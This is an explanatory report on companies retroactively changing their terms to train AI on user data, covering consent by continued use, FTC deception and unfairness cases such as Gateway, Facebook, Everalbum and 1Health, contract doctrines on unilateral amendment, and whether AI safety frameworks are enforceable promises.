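WeTransfer, a service for sending large files, made a smaller concession in July 2025. Malwarebytes' *WeTransfer walks back clause that said it would train AI* (2025) quotes the company's new clause 6.3, which let it use customers' files for "commercializing" and improving its services, including to improve machine-learning models. The models were for content moderation, but the word "including" meant the clause did not limit the licence to that use. Creative professionals, who often use WeTransfer for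 confidential work, threatened a boycott. The company replied that it did not use any AI on the files people sent, PPC Land reported, and it replaced the clause on 15 July.

The replacement wording, reproduced in Digital Camera World's *Is WeTransfer using your photos to train AI?*, removes the mention of machine learning but does not forbid using content for it. WeTransfer may still use content for "operating, developing, and improving the Service", in line with its privacy policy. Adobe's customers had objected to a very similar phrase the year before. Adobe wrote down what it would not do, whereas WeTransfer deleted the words that had alarmed people and gave its assurance in a separate statement.

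Slack, the workplace messaging service, was criticised in 2024 over privacy principles it had not changed. A commentary quoted in the blog post *Updated Adobe Terms of Use* blames the company for failing to update them when generative AI arrived. Wording about analysing customers' data can sound harmless when the likely result is a better search box. Fear grew because the same wording could now describe training a chatbot. The commentary credits the outcry with getting both Slack and Adobe to update their documents.

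Users of VSCO, a photo-editing and sharing app, were largely right to worry about AI training. In May 2026 the photographer Simon Migaj read VSCO's terms and found a licence to "develop, train, and improve AI or machine learning models". In PetaPixel's *VSCO Terms of Use Explained* (2026), chief executive Eric Wittman said VSCO never trained on paying members' content but might use what free members posted publicly. A separate VSCO standards page extended this to generative models, including ones built by partner companies. Free members who objected could switch to a paid membership or stop posting publicly.

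In November VSCO changed its terms to state that it does not and will not train AI on users' photos, according to gen-ai.news' *VSCO Updates Its Policy to Explicitly State It Won't Train AI* (2026). The article describes the old wording as ambiguous, but Wittman had been quite clear about it six months earlier. By giving up a permission it had openly defended, VSCO strengthened its promise to free members more than the others did, though the change came too late for photos already used in training.

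### Which changes escape public pressure

Customers can get a company to rewrite a clause, sometimes within a fortnight, but the reversals are weaker evidence that customers can stop a practice. Zoom, Adobe and WeTransfer all said they were not training generative models on the material in question, so by their own account they gave up a right they were not using. Companies that want the data tend to hold out longer or concede less. Meta went ahead with its advertising change in December 2025 although 36 groups had asked the FTC to stop it, and Anthropic's training arrangement was still in place the following July.

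In October 2026, Etsy, the marketplace for handmade goods, expanded its rights to train AI on what sellers upload, according to *Etsy Expands AI Training Rights Over Seller Content* (Morton, 2026). After a backlash, it revised the terms in November to address the fear that AI would produce copies of sellers' products. But it had still not identified a way for US sellers to opt out, according to *Etsy Revises AI Training Terms Following Seller Backlash* (Morton, 2026).

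The people who complained were also unusual. Photographers, designers and Etsy sellers earn a living from their files, and many belong to communities where a screenshot of a bad clause spreads quickly. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash has as much privacy to lose, but has no trade association and may not want to discuss it in public.

The known cases are also only those where somebody looked. VSCO's licence had drawn complaints in 2024, when the version quoted in iMore's *VSCO updates Terms of Use to include a “non-exclusive worldwide license”* did not include the words "perpetual" and "irrevocable". Both were there by May 2026, so VSCO apparently added them in between. A change is more likely to go unnoticed if the company makes it on a help page that triggers no email, or if an old, broad clause already covers the new practice and the company doesn't have to edit anything. Engineers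 could also ignore a promise while its wording stays the same, and even the most careful reader would not be able to tell from the text.

### Whether staying counts as agreeing

Most people never complain. They carry on using the product, and many terms treat that as acceptance. The argument for doing so is simple:

1. The user knew about the new terms.
2. The user could have left.
3. The user chose to stay.

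If all three premises are true, it is reasonable to conclude that the user consented. People accept a bus company's new fares by continuing to take the bus, and nobody thinks the company should have collected their signatures. Courts apply separate tests to decide whether a contract was formed.

The evidence on whether people read terms counts heavily against the first premise. Companies could weaken it to say that the user had a fair chance to know, which is plausible for a prominent message about one change but much less so for an edited web page. DIYPhotography's *WeTransfer New ToS Cause an Uproar*, written by someone who uses the service all the time, includes a resolution to read the fine print from now on. If it took a scandal for someone who covers the trade to decide to read the terms, most customers probably never will.

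Someone who asks a free chatbot an occasional question can switch to another in minutes, but leaving takes longer for someone who relies on stored work. A customer who cancels Adobe has 30 days after the licence ends to move files out of its cloud, and after that Adobe may delete them. Chatbots can also store what they learn about a user. When King and colleagues did their study, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all offered features that carried details about a user from one chat to the next. A person who has spent two years teaching Wrenfield's chatbot about a business or an illness has to start again elsewhere, and a retroactive change affects the archives of these long-standing users most.

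Users who object to a developer's terms may not find better ones elsewhere. If all six large developers train on consumer chats by default, a user who leaves one for another over that default will face it again, although the opt-out may be easier to find. PetaPixel similarly said that people who refuse to license their pictures at all cannot use social media or most editing apps.

The second premise has a more basic problem when the change is retroactive. A user who leaves Wrenfield stops sending it new conversations, but the old ones stay in its archive. Unless the new terms exempt people who have left, or the user deletes everything before training begins, leaving does not amount to refusing. The bus passenger who objects to the new fare can avoid paying it by staying at home, but a user who objects to the new data terms may lose the product and still have their old chats used.

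Some of the people affected have no account to close. VSCO's licence covered the name, voice and likeness of anyone appearing in a member's content, including strangers in the background of a street photograph who had never accepted its terms. On Zoom, the account owner or administrator decides whether to enable AI features such as meeting summaries. Other participants receive a notice and can leave the call, but leaving is awkward during a job interview.

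The third premise is about choice, but continued use doesn't show whether a user agreed to the change. The people who open the app the next morning include some who welcome the change, some who resent it but have a deadline, and some who never heard of it. Clicking "accept" on a separate question about training would be better evidence of agreement, provided that declining was just as easy and didn't mean losing the product.

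### What companies can say in reply

The companies' best argument is that asking users to consent to every revision would be impractical at their scale. ChatGPT alone had 700 million users by August 2025, according to King and colleagues, and companies revise their terms for many reasons, including to correct typos. If every revision required new consent, a service would have to run under several versions of its terms at once or cut off everyone who ignored the request. Users would also get so many requests that they would stop reading them. The NameDrop result on information overload supports this concern.

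Companies can also argue that many users do not mind. Some people are glad to improve a product they like, or consider their data a fair exchange for a free account, which is roughly how VSCO justified its old rule for free members. An opt-in system loses the data of users who would have agreed but never changed the setting, and if the resulting model is worse, those users are worse off too. The backlashes do not show that most users object, since a few thousand angry photographers can attract wide news coverage even when millions of other customers are indifferent.

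This is a good defence of not asking about small changes, and a fair one for some forward-looking changes, where people who object can withhold their future data. It works less well for old conversations. A company isn't justified in using the data of people who mind just because many others don't, and asking is the obvious way to tell them apart. Asking need not add much interruption, either. Adobe in 2024 and Anthropic in 2025 both made customers click through a pop-up anyway. Adding a question to such a pop-up, with no answer already selected, takes little extra effort, and the company's main loss is the data of people who say no or don't reply.

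## Deception and unfairness: the FTC's cases on changed privacy promises

Wrenfield would rather not ask its users for permission to train on their old conversations. Whether US law requires it to ask depends mainly on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which long predates privacy policies and does not mention changed terms. Companies have to infer the rule from a few FTC cases, and in the four most relevant here, the company settled before any judge ruled on the FTC's reasoning.

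### The two tests

The FTC explained its test for deception in a 1983 policy statement. A company breaks the law if it makes a material statement or omission that is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone or that anyone lost money.

Unfairness is harder to prove than deception. Under a three-part test that Congress added to the Act in 1994, the FTC must show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers could not reasonably avoid the injury, and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh it. The FTC has long held that a small harm to a large number of people can be substantial, but that distress alone usually is not.

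The FTC needs the unfairness test because a company can make a retroactive change without publishing a false statement. Suppose Wrenfield left conversations out of training for two years, then posted a new policy saying it may now use them. Each policy accurately described the company's practice when it was posted. To call the change deceptive, the FTC has to argue that the old policy was also a promise about the future.

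An unfairness charge avoids that argument because it concerns what the company does to people who have already handed over their data. They could not have avoided the new use when they typed their messages, because the company had not announced it. An accurate new policy does not help them, since they decided to share those messages up to two years before it appeared.

### Gateway Learning and the first retroactive change

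Gateway Learning sold the Hooked on Phonics reading products to parents through its website. Its privacy policy promised that the company did not "sell, rent or loan any personally identifiable information" without the customer's explicit consent. It also promised never to give anyone information about children under 13.

According to the FTC's *Complaint* (2004), Gateway began renting customers' names, addresses, phone numbers and purchase histories to marketers in April 2003, along with their children's age ranges and gender. On 20 June it revised its policy to say it might share customers' details with "reputable companies". It did not tell existing customers about the change, and it kept renting the data of parents who had shopped under the old promise. It suspended the rentals on 1 July. Gateway had therefore broken its promise for about two months, then relied on a retroactive change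 for eleven days.

The FTC charged that the rentals were deceptive because they contradicted the promise, and that applying the new policy to old data was unfair. It also charged Gateway with deception because the company had promised to notify customers of material changes and had not done so.

Two details of the case matter for Wrenfield. Gateway's promise, like Wrenfield's, was in the present tense ("We do not"), and the FTC read it to mean that Gateway *would not* share the data. The injury was also rather slight. In its *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2004), the FTC described it as unwanted mail and telemarketing calls.

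The FTC's *Decision and Order* (2004) barred Gateway from sharing the old data, or applying any later material change to data it already held, without the affected customers' opt-in consent. This was stricter than Gateway's amendment clause, which had offered customers only a chance to opt out. Howard Beales, who ran the FTC's consumer-protection bureau, summed up the principle when the FTC announced the settlement, saying, "You can change the rules but not after the game has been played." The company also had to hand over $4,608, its entire earnings from the rentals.

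Visa, the payment-card company, was worried about how far this principle went. It wrote to the FTC that a federal privacy rule let financial institutions share data in new ways if they gave customers a revised notice and a reasonable chance to opt out. The FTC (2004) replied that the Gateway order did not interpret that rule, and that the opt-in requirement was "appropriate under these circumstances", which included a broken promise and an unannounced change to the privacy policy. The FTC did not tell Visa that every company must get opt-in consent for every retroactive change, so companies that prefer opt-out can still cite its answer.

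### Facebook, from the 2009 settings change to the 2019 penalty

Facebook gave its users much more notice than Gateway had, but the FTC still charged it. In November 2009 Facebook changed its privacy policy so that certain information, including a user's profile picture and list of friends, counted as "publicly available". In December it applied this designation to information users had already provided, overriding settings they had chosen to keep it private. According to the FTC's *Complaint* (2012), about 586,000 users had blocked their friends' apps from seeing any of their profile information, and all of them lost that protection.

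Facebook made every user click through several pages of explanation, which it called the Privacy Wizard. There it announced changes "to give you more control of your information" and let users keep their "Old Settings" for ten types of information, such as photos and birthdays. It said it would keep some details public, giving name and current city as examples, but did not adequately explain that friend lists users had restricted to friends would become visible to everyone.

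The FTC charged Facebook with deception because it promised users more control in its Privacy Wizard without mentioning the control they were losing. It charged unfairness because Facebook had applied the change to information it already held without users' "informed consent". The injury was non-financial, since a list of friends could reveal someone's sexual orientation or business contacts to an employer, or help an unwelcome person work out where a user lived.

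This case is the closest precedent for the pop-ups that AI companies use. It suggests that a company cannot rely on users having clicked "next" if the screens hid what they would have objected to.

Facebook settled without paying anything. The FTC's *Decision and Order* (2012) banned it from misrepresenting how it protected users' information and required outside assessments of its privacy programme every two years for 20 years. Before sharing users' non-public information with a third party in a way that materially exceeded their settings, Facebook also had to explain the sharing separately from its privacy policy and get users' "affirmative express consent".

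The FTC (2012) believed this clause would prevent another change like the one in December 2009. But the clause applies only to sharing with third parties, and a company that trains its own model on its users' posts may not be sharing them with anyone. The consent clause would not have stopped Facebook from training a model this way, though Facebook would still have had to describe the practice truthfully.

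The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2019) alleges that Facebook was soon deceiving users again despite the order. Around the time of the settlement, Facebook added a warning to its privacy settings page that apps used by a person's friends could see what that person shared. It removed the warning four months after the order took effect, although the sharing continued. In 2014 it announced that it would stop giving developers data about users' friends, but it let dozens of favoured developers keep collecting the data, some until June 2018.

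The department also treated a change in wording as a misrepresentation of how much control users had. In April 2018 Facebook updated its data policy to say that it would use face recognition "if it is turned on", which implied that users had to opt in. But tens of millions of people with an older version of the feature already had it turned on and had to opt out.

Anthropic's phrase "if you choose to allow us to" has a similar weakness, since the training switch in its pop-up was already on. But Claude users had to pass a screen showing the switch before they could continue, and Facebook's order did not bind Anthropic. The comparison gives companies a reason to word such phrases carefully, but it does not come close to showing that Anthropic broke the law.

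Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its 2018 revenue. The FTC (2019) called it the largest penalty ever imposed on a company for violating consumers' privacy. Facebook also had to set up an independent privacy committee on its board, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had to certify compliance every quarter and was personally liable for false statements. The company needed users' consent before using face recognition in any way that materially exceeded what it had told them. Unlike the 2012 clause, this one covered Facebook's own use of the data. Two of the five commissioners voted against sending the settlement to the Justice Department for filing.

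Most of the $5 billion case against Facebook concerned breaches of an existing order, though people often cite the figure as the price of breaking a privacy promise. A company with no order against it faces much milder consequences, as Facebook did in 2012. Even an order can be disputed later. The FTC's *Commission Decision Regarding Section 5(b) Modification Authority* responds to objections from Meta, as Facebook is now called. Meta had challenged the agency's power to modify the order on its privacy practices, which was in effect an objection to a unilateral amendment.

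### Everalbum and the deletion of models

Everalbum ran Ever, an app for storing photos and videos. In 2017 it added a feature that used face recognition to group photos by the people in them. Everalbum had indicated that it would apply face recognition only if users turned it on. The FTC alleged that the company switched the feature on automatically for everyone outside three US states and the European Union, and that those users could not turn it off. Everalbum also told people who deactivated their accounts that it would delete their content, but it kept their photos and videos indefinitely.

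The FTC alleged that Everalbum had broken its promises rather than rewritten them to cover old data, which made this an ordinary deception case. The remedy in the 2021 settlement was unusual. Everalbum paid no money, but it had to delete the photos and videos of users who had deactivated their accounts, along with the models it had built from users' photos. It also had to get express consent before using face recognition on anyone's photos.

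The order covered any model or algorithm "developed in whole or in part" with biometric information from Ever's users, as quoted by the Washington Legal Foundation (2021), a legal group that favours free markets. The foundation thought this was probably the first FTC settlement of its kind. However, the agency's 2019 order against Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that harvested Facebook data, had also covered algorithms derived from that data. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, called the approach a "course correction". The law firm Akin Gump noted in *FTC Requires Company to Delete Proprietary Algorithm* that earlier settlements, including one with Google and YouTube over children's information, had let companies keep what they built with improperly obtained data.

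Read literally, the remedy would require Wrenfield to delete its main chatbot model and train a new one. The model was built "in part" on the forbidden archive, even if the archive supplied only one word in a thousand, and engineers cannot remove the archive from the finished model. Retraining could cost more than any refund the FTC might win, so model deletion is the sanction a company has most reason to fear for a first offence.

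Deletion is also less certain than it sounds. Everalbum had closed the Ever app in August 2020, before the settlement, according to *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created from Unlawfully Acquired Data*, by the law firm Weil. Its remaining business, Paravision, sold face-recognition technology. Ordering the removal of a language model that millions of people use at work would be a much bigger step than ordering a small company to delete its face-recognition models. The FTC might hesitate to take that step, and a company with that much at stake would probably fight in court. It is also unclear whether "in part" would cover the next model if Wrenfield had used the tainted one to write training text for it.

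### 1Health and a change the company never used

The genetic-testing company 1Health.io, formerly Vitagene, sold DNA kits with health reports. Its original privacy policy allowed it to share customers' information only in limited circumstances. In April and December 2020 it posted new policies that let it share that information with many more kinds of third parties and for many more purposes. The new terms also applied to people who had bought a kit before April, and 1Health did not notify those customers directly.

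The FTC's *Vitagene, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2023) acknowledges that 1Health never carried out the wider sharing its new policies allowed. The agency still alleged that the policies were unfair. In its view, 1Health broke the law by posting material changes that covered previously collected genetic data without notifying customers or getting their consent.

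This is the furthest the FTC has gone in these cases. The law firm Wilson Sonsini, in *FTC Announces Proposed Settlement with 1Health.io Genetic Testing Firm* (2023), objected that the agency never explained how the change had caused substantial injury or was likely to. The FTC had listed harms that might follow if someone disclosed genetic data, but nobody had done so under the new terms. The firm added that courts had doubted the FTC's theories of harm in earlier privacy cases. The objection is strong because, although a policy can make harm more likely by permitting it, showing that the policy is "likely to cause" harm has to take more than showing that it would allow it.

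The other charges were more conventional. The company had claimed to "exceed industry-standard security practices" while leaving the health reports of at least 2,383 customers in publicly accessible online storage, despite at least three warnings. The FTC alleged that it also misled people about deleting their data and destroying their saliva samples.

1Health agreed to pay $75,000. The FTC sent refunds to more than 2,400 people in 2024 (FTC, 2024), which works out at no more than about $31 each. The company also had to set up a security programme, submit to outside assessments for 20 years, and tell its laboratories to destroy DNA samples they had kept for more than 180 days. When the FTC finalised the order, it said 1Health could no longer share health data with third parties without affirmative express consent, including data provided before the 2020 changes.

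In the FTC's announcement of the case, an official said the Act prohibits "unilaterally applying material privacy policy changes to previously collected data". That statement goes further than the agency's careful reply to Visa nineteen years earlier. The FTC had become more confident in the principle, but no court had confirmed it in the meantime.

### The 2024 warning, and the FTC since

On 13 February 2024 the FTC applied the principle to AI in a post on its technology blog. It argued that AI developers face a conflict of interest, because their easiest source of new training data may be the user data they have promised to protect. It warned that a company may be acting unfairly or deceptively if it starts using customers' data for AI training and tells them only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to its terms. It cited the Gateway and 1Health cases in support. It also noted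 that users may find it hard to switch services after a company has attracted them with privacy promises and then withdrawn those promises.

The blog post is a warning from FTC staff and isn't binding. If Wrenfield ignored it, the FTC would still have to prove deception or unfairness under Section 5. A rule would have been much stronger, because the Commission can seek civil penalties from a company that knowingly breaks one. To make a rule, the Commission has to publish a proposal, take comments and vote.

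In *Again, AI Does Not Change The Law* (2024), the law firm Crowell & Moring similarly described the FTC's post as a restatement of existing guidance. But the firm also told clients that they must announce changes to their privacy commitments and not apply them retroactively, which is sensible advice and stricter than what the FTC wrote. The FTC warned about quiet changes and did not say whether a company may apply a change retroactively if it announces the change prominently and lets people opt out. VentureBeat criticized the warning as late in *The FTC warned about quiet TOS changes for AI training*, because Google had already updated its privacy policy in July 2023.

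The post was still on the FTC's website at the end of May 2026, but this is weak evidence of what the Commission plans to do, because leaving an old post online takes no effort. Its actions since the change of administration in 2025 have been mixed. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, to explain how their companion chatbots affect children and how the companies use what people tell the chatbots. It did not accuse any company of breaking a promise in these orders.

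In December 2025 the Commission cancelled a 2024 order against Rytr, whose AI tool could write fake customer reviews. It concluded that the original complaint had not met the requirements of the FTC Act and that the order burdened AI innovation. The FTC had brought the case, which did not involve privacy, partly on an unfairness theory that relied on harm the tool might cause. A Commission that rejected that reasoning would probably be reluctant to repeat the 1Health charge against an AI company that had changed its policy but not yet used the data.

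Thirty-six advocacy groups asked the FTC to stop Meta from using chatbot conversations for advertising, which gave the agency a chance to act on a changed practice. But their case was difficult under the precedents, because Meta's change applied to future conversations and the FTC's cases on changed policies all concern data collected before the change.

### Applying the tests to Wrenfield

Suppose first that Wrenfield edits its policy silently and trains on the two-year archive. This is very close to what Gateway did, and the FTC would have good grounds to charge both deception and unfairness. To show deception, it could argue that "We do not use your conversations to train our models" was a promise covering conversations held while it was posted, and that training on them made it false. To show unfairness, it could argue that users could not avoid a change they did not know about, and that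 Wrenfield could have obtained much of the benefit by asking their permission.

The unfairness charge is weakest on injury. Gateway's customers got calls from strangers, and Facebook's users had private information exposed, but a company can train a model on conversations without showing them to anyone. A model may memorise and repeat a passage, but Wrenfield would argue that this is rare and that it had removed names and filtered out sensitive details. The FTC could reply that a small risk spread over millions of medical and legal conversations adds up to a substantial injury. No court has settled whether training alone causes such an injury, so the FTC would be wise to put the deception charge first, because that charge does not require proof of injury.

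If Wrenfield made the silent edit but never trained on the archive, the FTC could rely only on its theory from 1Health. Any prediction would be a guess, but Wrenfield would probably win.

In another version, Wrenfield emails every user to explain in plain words that training will include old conversations. The email gives them 30 days and a link that lets them refuse and keep the service. Deception would be hard to prove unless the email hid something important, as Facebook's Wizard did. The unfairness charge would depend on whether users could reasonably have avoided the change. People who read the email could have, but not those who had abandoned their accounts or whose email provider filed the message as spam, and the research on how little people read suggests that many others would miss it too.

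The FTC's orders require opt-in consent, but they do not decide this version because they bind only the companies that signed them, and the FTC imposed the requirement after worse conduct. The rule Visa cited also shows that regulators have accepted opt-out for changes affecting much more sensitive financial information. However, the FTC's 2023 statement described the Act as prohibiting unilateral changes to the treatment of old data and mentioned no exception for opt-out. My best reading of the precedents would be no more reliable than anyone else's, and a cautious lawyer would tell Wrenfield to leave out accounts that never opened the email.

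Wrenfield could instead ask each user a separate question, with neither answer preselected, and train only on the conversations of those who said yes. The FTC ordered Gateway to get consent this way, and the agency would have little apparent reason to object if the question was clear. Some doubt remains about other people's information, which none of the four cases addresses. A user who described a sister's illness can agree to the use of the conversation, but the sister has not agreed to it.

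Anthropic's 2025 change falls between emailing users an opt-out and asking them afresh. The company described the new training openly and excluded dormant chats, which makes the case against it much weaker than the one against Gateway or Facebook. The FTC's best argument would concern resumed chats. If users learned only from a help page that adding one message to an old chat made the whole chat available for training, the agency could argue that Anthropic had failed to disclose a material fact. It is uncertain whether the FTC would consider that argument worth trying or whether it would succeed.

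### What a first offence costs

The financial risk is small for most companies, which have no FTC order against them, because the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5. It can seek civil penalties when a company breaks an existing order. In 2011 these could reach $16,000 per violation, and the maximum has since risen with inflation to more than $50,000. For a company with millions of users, these penalties can add up quickly.

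For decades the FTC made up for this by asking federal courts to order companies to give back what they had gained. The Supreme Court ended that in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), a payday-lending case. It held unanimously that Section 13(b) of the Act, on which the FTC had relied, lets courts order a company to stop a practice but not to return money.

The FTC can still seek refunds by a slower route. It has to win a case before its own administrative tribunal, wait for the order to become final, and then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. That is hard to prove against a company that published its new policy, even if hardly anyone noticed. Companies can also agree to pay, as 1Health did two years after the ruling, but they now negotiate knowing that the FTC would struggle to force them to.

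Refunds would be an awkward remedy for chatbot users in any case. Gateway's profit was easy to calculate because marketers had paid for the lists. Nobody can say how much of a model's revenue comes from one archive, and users on free plans have paid nothing that Wrenfield could return. Deleting the model avoids this problem. *AMG* also limited courts' power to order monetary relief, and an order to delete a model is closer to an order to stop using the data than to an order to pay. That may make deletion more attractive to the FTC, although a company could argue in court that destroying a valuable model is in effect a financial penalty.

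The FTC has also rarely used its theory of retroactive changes. The Gateway, Facebook and 1Health cases span nearly twenty years, and the 2024 post cites only two of them. Because all three companies settled, the cases contain allegations and agreed duties but no findings. The FTC notes that a complaint is not a ruling that a company broke the law, and that settling is not an admission that it did.

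FTC orders also expire. Gateway's duty to ask before applying changes to old data was due to end on 10 September 2024, when AI training was giving many companies a reason to reuse such data. For companies not under an order, the chance of an investigation depends on the commissioners' priorities that year. A company deciding whether to reuse an archive has to estimate how the commissioners will view AI and privacy several years later, after it has trained the model and sold access to it.

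### Whether a safety promise could count

The 1Health case offers one way to think about a broken promise in a safety framework. The FTC treated the company's claim about security as deceptive because its safeguards fell far short of it. An AI company that says it has tested a model for dangerous abilities, or protected it against theft, is also making a factual claim about safeguards. If the claim is false, the FTC can call it a misrepresentation without a special law on AI safety.

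Materiality is the main obstacle, because the FTC's test, as quoted in *Facebook, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2011), concerns a consumer's "choice of or conduct regarding a product". 1Health's customers sent in their own DNA, and its claim appeared on a page written for them. By contrast, an AI company's framework on biological weapons mostly protects people who may never use its chatbot. Few subscribers read the framework, and fewer still would cancel over a change to a capability threshold.

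The FTC would have a better case if the company used the framework to sell its product. Some businesses choose a supplier partly for its reputation on safety, and some people pay for a chatbot because they trust the company behind it. If Wrenfield advertised that it "never releases a model before independent experts have tested it", and then released one without that testing, customers could reasonably say the claim had influenced them. The same sentence in the middle of a long technical policy would be much weaker evidence that it had influenced customers.

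Promises about future conduct are even harder to enforce. A company that promises to pause development while secretly planning to continue has misled people from the start, but proving that would require internal documents. If the company meant the promise and later withdrew it openly, neither statement was false. Safety frameworks also state that the company may revise them, so a reasonable reader would not take every commitment as permanent. Unfairness solved this problem for old conversations but offers little help here, because subscribers have not handed over anything that the company is now using in breach of its promise, and they can stop paying when the framework changes.

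The FTC would therefore have its strongest case against a company that breaks a safety promise while the promise is still on its website. State laws such as California's Senate Bill 53 avoid the argument about materiality by requiring large developers to follow their published frameworks whether or not any customer has read them.

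## Contract and data-protection law: when earlier terms still hold

The FTC acts for the public and chooses its own cases, so a Wrenfield user who wants to hold the company to its earlier statement about training needs their own legal right. The most obvious source is the contract. But the contract lets Wrenfield change its terms, and a promise that one side can cancel at any time may not legally count as a promise.

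### The illusory promise

Under US law a contract needs consideration, meaning that each side gives or promises something in exchange for what it gets. "I will paint your fence if I feel like it" fails this test because the speaker hasn't committed to anything a court could enforce. Lawyers call this an illusory promise. A broad unilateral amendment clause can also make a promise illusory. If Wrenfield agrees not to train on conversations, but may rewrite that term at any time and apply the new version to conversations it already holds, it can still train on those conversations whenever it chooses to change the term.

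In *Harris v. Blockbuster Inc* (2009), the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas applied this reasoning to a company's online terms. Under a deal with Facebook, Blockbuster told the site which films customers rented online, and Facebook showed this to their friends. Cathryn Harris and other customers sued under a federal law that forbids such disclosures without written consent and sets damages of $2,500 per violation. Blockbuster replied that its customers had agreed to individual arbitration. But the same terms let Blockbuster change anything in them, "including without limitation the Privacy Policy, with or without notice", and changes took effect once posted.

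The court held that the arbitration clause was illusory under Texas law. Nothing in the terms stopped Blockbuster from applying an amendment to a dispute that had already arisen, so it could have dropped its own duty to arbitrate at any time. Blockbuster had not tried to do this, but the court thought having the power was enough. It contrasted the terms with Halliburton's arbitration programme, which the Texas Supreme Court had upheld. Halliburton had promised that amendments would not affect disputes it already knew about. Lawyers call such a term a savings clause, and Wrenfield could write one like this: "No change to this section will apply to conversations you had before the change."

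Courts still apply the doctrine. In 2024 a federal court in Virginia refused to enforce an online retailer's arbitration clause because the retailer could change its terms unilaterally, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Arbitration Clause Rendered Illusory and Unenforceable by Unilateral Amendment Clause* (2024).

These rulings help privacy plaintiffs less than they seem to. Blockbuster's customers used the doctrine to escape a duty of their own and relied on a statute for their actual claim. A Wrenfield user wants to enforce the company's duty, and a court that declared the training promise illusory would release Wrenfield from it. Users need a court to uphold the promise and restrict the company's power to amend it.

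### Limits on the power to amend

In *Badie v. Bank of America* (1998), the California Court of Appeal ruled for bank customers who had challenged a new term on disputes. In half-page notices enclosed with monthly statements from June 1992, the bank told customers that either side could now send any dispute to arbitration or a court-appointed referee, and that customers who kept using their credit cards would accept this for "all past and future transactions". The bank relied on a clause that let it change "any term, condition, service or feature" of the account. The trial judge had upheld the new term, despite being unable to conclude that customers in general had read or understood it.

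On appeal, the bank argued that any change was valid as long as it gave notice, the only step its clause required. The appeal court answered that a power to amend is not "carte blanche". A company must use it in good faith, which rules out trying to "recapture" an opportunity it gave up when it made the contract. The court added that the whole agreement could be challenged as illusory if the power were unlimited. It therefore read the clause as covering only subjects dealt with in the original agreement, and dispute resolution was not one of them.

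Both sides could use *Badie* in a case against Wrenfield. The users would argue that Wrenfield attracted them by giving up the chance to train on their conversations and is now trying to recapture it. Wrenfield would point out that its original terms already covered training, so it was changing an existing term rather than adding a new kind of term.

A 1924 case discussed in *Badie* is closer to the question of old data. A San Francisco savings bank had promised interest on all deposits, and its depositors had agreed that it could amend its bylaws without telling them. It then stopped paying interest on accounts that had been dormant for ten years. When some of these accounts passed to California, the state challenged the amendment and won, because the bank had materially changed the depositors' contract without notice or consent. The court also remarked that once a bank gives notice of such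 a change, the new terms apply to later deposits. If conversations are like deposits, Wrenfield may change the terms for new ones but not for its archive. A modern judge might reject the comparison, since unpaid interest is an obvious loss of money and training on a chat is not.

Other states give companies more freedom to change their terms. In *Canteen v. Charlotte Metro Credit Union* (2024), the Supreme Court of North Carolina upheld an arbitration clause that a credit union had added by notice. It found that the change was consistent with good faith and that the contract was not illusory. *Pocket Arbitration!* (North Carolina Law Review, 2026) objects that good faith should have prevented the clause from applying to claims that already existed. OpenAI and Anthropic both choose California law in their consumer terms, so *Badie* matters more to their users than *Canteen* does.

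Good faith becomes an issue only if the user has accepted the new terms. Joe Douglas bought long-distance telephone service from America Online. Talk America later took over that business and posted a revised contract on its website, adding charges, an arbitration clause and a ban on class actions. Douglas paid automatically by credit card, so he had no reason to visit the site. When he discovered the charges and sued, Talk America demanded arbitration.

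The US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit sided with the customer in *Douglas v. Talk America* (2007). *Ninth Circuit Strikes Down Contract Amendments Unilaterally Posted to Website* (Kim, 2007) explains that the judges treated the revised contract as an offer, which Douglas could not accept without knowing it existed. They held that customers have "no obligation to check the terms on a periodic basis". Otherwise a customer would have to visit the site every day and compare the posted contract with the old one word by word.

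The opinion does not indicate whether Douglas had originally agreed that the company could amend the contract by posting new terms, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine noted in *Amending Terms of Service* (2007). A company with a clause allowing this can therefore argue that its customers accepted the method in advance. Anthropic's consumer terms contain such a clause, but Anthropic did not need it in 2025 because it made users click through a pop-up. *Douglas* is most useful against a company like Wrenfield that changes a page without telling anyone.

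### What a user would have to prove

A user suing Wrenfield must first show that the sentence about training was part of the contract, even though it appeared in a privacy policy. The user must then show that the change was invalid, that Wrenfield trained on the old conversations, and usually that this caused a loss. Loss is hard to prove for someone who cannot identify any harm, and even if the user wins, a liability cap like OpenAI's would limit the award.

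In January 2025 a LinkedIn Premium subscriber sued the company in California, alleging that it had disclosed customers' private messages for AI training and then quietly amended its privacy policy to protect itself. LinkedIn denied the allegations, and the subscriber withdrew the suit less than two weeks later, before the court could rule on the policy change.

### Safety policies and reliance

A safety framework is even harder to enforce as a contract, because the company publishes it and nobody gives anything in return. Subscribers pay for access to a model, usually without either side mentioning the framework. A large customer could negotiate to include it in the contract. If a hospital attached the current version of Wrenfield's testing policy to its purchase contract, Wrenfield could still rewrite the policy on its website, but it would owe the hospital what the attached version promised.

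People without a contract can sometimes bring a claim called promissory estoppel, which protects those who reasonably relied on a promise. They have to show that the company made a clear promise that it should have expected them to act on, that they acted on it and lost out by doing so, and that a court can avoid injustice only by enforcing the promise.

Suppose an engineer turns down a better-paid job because Wrenfield's recruiters promised that the company would never release a model without outside testing. A year later, Wrenfield drops the requirement. The engineer gave up higher pay in reliance on the promise, but Wrenfield would argue that it was unreasonable to rely on a framework open to revision. Even if the engineer won, a court would be more likely to award the lost pay than to order Wrenfield to test its models.

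Someone who fears that a stranger will use Wrenfield's model to make a biological weapon has no such claim, because they never took a job or signed a contract in reliance on the framework.

### Purpose limitation in Europe

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, a company needs a legal ground for each use of personal data, even if its contract permits that use, so it can't authorise a new use just by editing its terms. Britain kept a close copy, the UK GDPR, after leaving the EU.

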